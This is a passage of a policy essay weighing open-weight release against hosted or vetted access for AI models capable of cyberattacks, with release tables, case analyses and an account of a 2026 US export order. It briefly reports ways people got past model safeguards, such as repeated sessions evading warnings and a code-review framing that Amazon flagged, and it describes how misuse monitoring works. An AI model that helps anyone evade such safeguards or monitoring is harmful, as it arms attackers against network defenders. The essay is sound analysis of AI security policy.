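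An advocate of openness could reply that publication speeds up repairs, because many more people can look for flaws and fix them. If publication raises the repair rate from 10% to 25%, immediate release gives a total of 4,000, which is better than the 5,300 from a delay with no such increase. But if the rate also rises when the open model is released after the delay, delaying is better, with a total of about 2,100.

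The example assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that a fix protects everyone at once, that defenders and attackers find the same 1,000 flaws, and that attackers neither steal the model nor learn about a flaw from its patch. These assumptions all make the delay look more useful than it would be. However, defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first, so the 531 that remain may be less harmful than the 469 they have fixed.

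The most important assumption is that attackers can't find any of the flaws without the new model. If attackers can find many of them with weaker models or their own skill, slower repairs during the delay leave users exposed. AISLE's results are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### Whether restriction is pointless

Uren argued in June 2026 that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos moot. He cited an independent evaluation that found Kimi 2.5, which came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5, competitive on structured security tasks. He also thought the safeguards on hosted models did little. In more than 1,000 sessions, the man who broke into 14 companies triggered ten warnings, and none of them stopped him for long. A model often can't tell a criminal from a legitimate tester because their requests look the same. Uren called keeping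 models as good as Mythos 5 from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a world where everyone has one on their desk.

Uren's evidence is strong for ordinary hacking, but the dispute was largely about novel flaws. He accepted that Kimi 2.5 was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and that attackers couldn't simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign. A month later, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control in any of the 41 exploit tasks. So most attackers still lacked the capability that people wanted to restrict.

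His argument held up well as a forecast. Less than five months after he wrote, Moonshot published a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, though probably not one that most people could run on a desktop computer. But that doesn't mean restriction was pointless, because defenders could use those months. The Five Eyes security agencies, whose warning prompted his essay, had urged organisations to prepare, which takes time.

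Lambert took a more radical view in the autumn, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought was as capable as Mythos. More than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, he saw little public sign of harm.

He returned to the subject on October 30, after "Black October" had begun. He largely stood by what he had written but was nervous about it. He noted that he isn't a security expert, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the turbulence ahead. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability instead of catastrophe.

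The lack of a disaster in GLM-5.3's first month doesn't establish what would have happened after an open release in April. By September, defenders had spent five months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, and an open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before that work began. A month is also a short time for attackers to build agents around a new model, and it is hard to see what they do with a downloaded copy. Lambert was still right to test the warnings against events, and a disaster in the first month would have been strong evidence for them.

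Shevlane and Dafoe would object to Uren's argument because their rule is not to count what others might publish. The rule suits AI models better than it suits a field with thousands of researchers, because few companies can train a model near the frontier. In AISI's July tests on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would probably have been further behind. The four-to-seven-month lag depends partly on developers' decisions about whether to release such models, so a developer can't treat it as fixed.

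The rule no longer applies once a rival has published its weights. Attackers can then get those weights regardless of what anyone else decides, so a developer should count them as already available to attackers.

### Models for which the claim holds

As of December 2026, the claim holds best for models that are no better at attacks than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers with enough hardware already have a model that can attack small company networks about as well as Mythos 5 could, so withholding another would do little to stop them. The developer should still test exploit writing separately, because nobody has shown that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at that skill.

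The claim is false for the strongest closed models. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 times. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in September. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, then counting from that date, an open model as good as GPT-6 Astra should appear between January and April 2027. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027. Until then, publishing a model this capable would give nearly all attackers something they don't have.

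Even when an equally capable model is already available, some attackers may not be able to afford to run it. If a developer released a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro but small enough for an ordinary laptop, the best-equipped gangs would gain little, but a beginner who can't afford a server would gain a great deal. That beginner would otherwise have to use a hosted model from a company that can close the account.

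## Apply the tests to three releases

Most hacking tool developers could publish their code or keep it private. Cobalt Strike's seller vetted its customers but saw little of what they did with their copies. A company that trains an AI model has more options, because it can host the model itself.

### Four forms of release

| Form | What the developer can undo | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Everything, unless someone steals the model | All outside defenders |
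| Offered to vetted users | Any customer's access | Defenders who don't qualify |
| Hosted for all, with safeguards | Anyone's access, and faults in the safeguards | Defenders whose work looks like an attack, and those who can't send data to another company |
| Published as weights | Nothing, once people have copies | People who can't afford the hardware, unless another company hosts the model |

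Closing an account stops further use, but its owner keeps any exploits the model has already written. Vetting can also fail. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic could still cut the group off as long as the group didn't have a copy of the weights.

A developer can start with a restrictive release and loosen it later. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It later offered GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers with standard safeguards, and if those safeguards failed, it could still limit access to vetted users again. Publishing the weights would remove that option. Delay can also be a mistake, since defenders can't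 get back the months they spent without the model, but the developer can end the delay.

### Three worked cases

Suppose someone cites Metasploit as a reason to publish each of three things: the weights of a hosted model that is better than any downloadable model, the weights of a model that only matches downloadable ones, and agent software that uses other people's models. The table applies the five premises of the argument from precedent to each.

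| Premise | Better model | Matching model | Agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers already have equivalents | No | Yes, if they can afford to run one | Mostly |
| Using it still takes skill | Not much | Not much | Depends on the model |
| It mostly exposes known flaws | No | Unclear until tested | Depends on the model |
| One user can do limited harm | No | No | Only if a model's host can cut the user off |
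| Defenders can repair what it reveals | In part | In part | In part |

The two models differ mainly in whether attackers already have an equivalent, and this changes the answer. If attackers can already download a model that takes little skill to use and runs many operations at once, releasing a similar one doesn't make those problems much worse.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of the better model. It took over AISI's hardest network in every run it completed, which no downloadable model has done. Defenders can repair only part of what such a model finds. Closed models also keep improving. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on it, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

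The history of Metasploit does not support publishing such a model. Cobalt Strike is a closer precedent, and it supports selling access to customers the developer has checked. Hosting the model for everyone can also be reasonable if the safeguards hold. The judgement against publishing would change if somebody else published equally capable weights, because withholding this model's weights would then protect very little. General hosting would no longer be reasonable if people found an easy way around the safeguards that worked for most attacks.

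The matching model is one that attacks networks about as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Here the precedent does support publication, because attackers gain little and some defenders gain a model they can run privately. The developer has to establish that the match is real, and average scores can hide an important difference. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* argues that models do best on software like their training material, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and worst on things like industrial control systems and medical devices. A new model that was average at everything else but unusually good at attacking hospital equipment would not be a real match, and evidence of such a difference would reverse the judgement. A much lower cost of running the model would also reverse it.

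Agent software is the case most like Metasploit. People publish the code, anyone can modify it, and it does nothing useful until the user supplies a missing part, which was mostly skill for Metasploit and is a model here. Attackers can often quickly build something similar themselves. The precedent therefore supports publishing most agent software, even though attackers will misuse some of it, as they reportedly did with Artex.

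This judgement would be wrong for software that lets a downloadable model do something it otherwise can't. OpenAI's Linux tests compared two models using the same agent software. To judge the software, its author needs to test one model with two versions of the software.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, failed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy. Suppose it made 12 more with new agent software and succeeded in three. If the software made no difference, all three successes would fall among the new attempts about one time in nine, so the author couldn't rule out luck. With five successes, the chance falls to about one in 54, and the author would have good reason to hold the software back.

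Even a careful test of this kind goes out of date, because agent software, unlike a Metasploit module, gets more capable whenever its users connect a better model. Software published in December can also be run with the models available the following June.

### How OpenAI vets its customers

Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks if misused. These customers can use it only through Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which has two levels of trusted access.

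Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Companies, governments and individuals over 18 can apply. According to OpenAI, individuals must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key.

Daybreak Red is for work that closely resembles an attack, such as writing exploits and breaking into a client's network with permission. Only businesses can apply, though a few individuals have access as exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval beyond Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion makes sense when places are scarce, but it probably favours a browser maker over a hospital with one administrator.

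The Blue level lifts the filters on certain models, but the models themselves still refuse the most sensitive requests. The Red level adds models trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of the previous generation of models on requests for exploit chains, login bypasses and similar work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests, and the test measures how often the models comply rather than how skilled they are, but it suggests that someone who qualifies only for Blue gets almost no help with this kind of research. In August OpenAI described both levels as open to approved individuals, so independent researchers have since lost the ordinary route to Red.

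Approved customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell access or build it into their own products. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen access key won't work from other addresses. An intruder already inside the customer's network might still get through, much as someone once used a hacked photocopier to request Cobalt Strike in a police department's name.

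OpenAI also monitors use, including by customers who have arranged for it not to keep their data. For these customers, it requires a system called Private Safety Processing. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) explains that this system looks for patterns across related requests, such as repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, and reports only the type of activity. OpenAI's staff don't see the requests, so they depend on the customer to investigate an alert. This works badly if the customer, or someone on its staff, is the attacker. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps customers' data for 30 days for its Fable 5 model.

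Vetting customers doesn't prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the new model to be more cautious about what its user intends. The company also advises Daybreak customers to run agents in isolation and use a review mode that checks risky actions before the agent takes them.

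### The restriction Saxe protested

Saxe's June essay attacks a "Mythos ban" without naming an order. The timing suggests the ban is the export-control directive that Anthropic received from the US Commerce Department on June 12, 2026. The directive covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released to the public.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. The order applied only to Anthropic. It barred foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, but not American citizens. Anthropic said it couldn't separate the two groups at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

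The cause was apparently a report from Amazon, whose researchers thought they might have found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

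If that is accurate, attackers already had what the order was meant to keep from them. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and a few minor findings don't show how much the technique could achieve. The letter gave no details, so outsiders couldn't check the government's account.

The legal basis was also unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

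More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government in an open letter to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. In a letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office (2026), members of both parties asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access and whether other developers had received such orders.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards, presumably because the government could check a short list of organisations but not the general public. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Fable was back worldwide. The restriction had lasted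 18 days.

Saxe was right that the government owed people evidence, and it gave almost none. But his history of hacking tools doesn't fit the order very well, because officials could switch a hosted model off and back on, which nobody could have done with Metasploit. When the order ended, the students and hobbyists he wanted to include still didn't get Mythos, because Anthropic had chosen in April to limit it to selected partners. They got Fable, with safeguards that many users had complained were too broad. Saxe also objected to developers passing security questions to weaker models, a practice unrelated to the order.

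### The costs of exclusion and the case for delay

Any vetted programme leaves out people who need access. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks got GPT-6 Cyber, while the independent maintainers whose code large companies depend on have no corporate security budget. Just Security makes a similar point about schools, hospitals and utilities, and expects many of them to move to services run by the few large companies with early access. They might well be safer there, but more of the world's security would then depend on those companies.

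Restricting access also leaves out people with expertise the insiders lack. The essay on Schneier on Security argues that about 50 companies, however well chosen, can't replace the expertise of people who work on medical devices or control systems, and that an attacker with that expertise could make good use of a model. It also objects to a private company deciding alone whose infrastructure gets defended first. It calls for independent audits, published figures on how well the models perform, and funded access for academics, but not for open weights.

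Saxe also complains that, in his experience, policy meetings include plenty of national-security analysts and AI researchers but few people who have defended a network. That may help explain why developers and officials underestimate how much a refused request hinders a defender during an incident.

The case for delay depends on what selected defenders can do before attackers catch up. According to Just Security, restricting Mythos "only buys time" because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. But software makers can use that time, and even overstretched open-source maintainers patched hundreds of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

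Most of the harms of exclusion are reasons to widen access, not to publish weights. A school that can't get into Daybreak could benefit from a cheap, simple hosted service, and it probably lacks the hardware to run a frontier model. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, although its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither money nor access. A developer that cites small defenders as a reason for caution should be able to say how many it has admitted.

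The June order gave supporters of open weights a better argument. A hospital in Canada that relied on Fable lost it on a Friday evening because of a dispute it had no part in. No government can do that to a model on the hospital's own computers. European organisations also had little access to Mythos in the spring, and the Trump administration reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 more organisations to Project Glasswing. For defenders outside the United States, relying on a hosted model is a risk because someone else can withdraw it. Keeping a somewhat weaker open model as a backup would reduce that risk without giving attackers the best model.

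Saxe's demand that evidence come before restriction is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can release it, watch what people do and tighten the safeguards if necessary. With published weights, the most useful evidence arrives after the developer can no longer act on it. Anyone who wants to publish the weights of a model more capable than those already available for download should therefore have to produce evidence beforehand. For a hosted model, anyone who wants to keep it from the public should have to justify the restriction and set a date for reviewing it.

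### Four common errors

One error is to consider only the most capable attacker, for example by pointing out that an intelligence agency already has the capability and stopping there. The man in Addis Ababa broke into 14 companies without an agency's resources, so a good analysis also covers what someone like him would gain. The same error can make a model look harmless. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, but most companies are much easier targets.

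Another mistake is to test a model without good agent software, or to stop the test too early. The signs are a report based on questions and answers in a chat window, or one that names the model but not the software, time limit or budget. These details can change the result. On ExploitBench, a test of writing browser exploits, OpenAI normally allows 300 turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap narrowed. A developer who had tested only with 300 turns would have overestimated the gap. Before a release, testers should give the model the best public agent software and keep raising the budget until the results stop improving.

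People also treat a lag as zero, usually by taking evidence that attackers will have a capability and concluding that they already have it. To avoid this mistake, evaluators can name the downloadable model that is supposed to be equivalent and run it on the same test. If it fails, they can estimate how many serious flaws defenders could fix before a downloadable model passes. Sometimes that number will be very small, and then the lag helps defenders little.

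The last error is to treat a lack of reported breaches as evidence of safety. Saxe did this in June, and Lambert came close to it in the autumn. The Equifax intruders went undetected for 76 days. If that were typical, a breach on the day of a release would still be undetected a month later, when commentators were noting that none had been reported.
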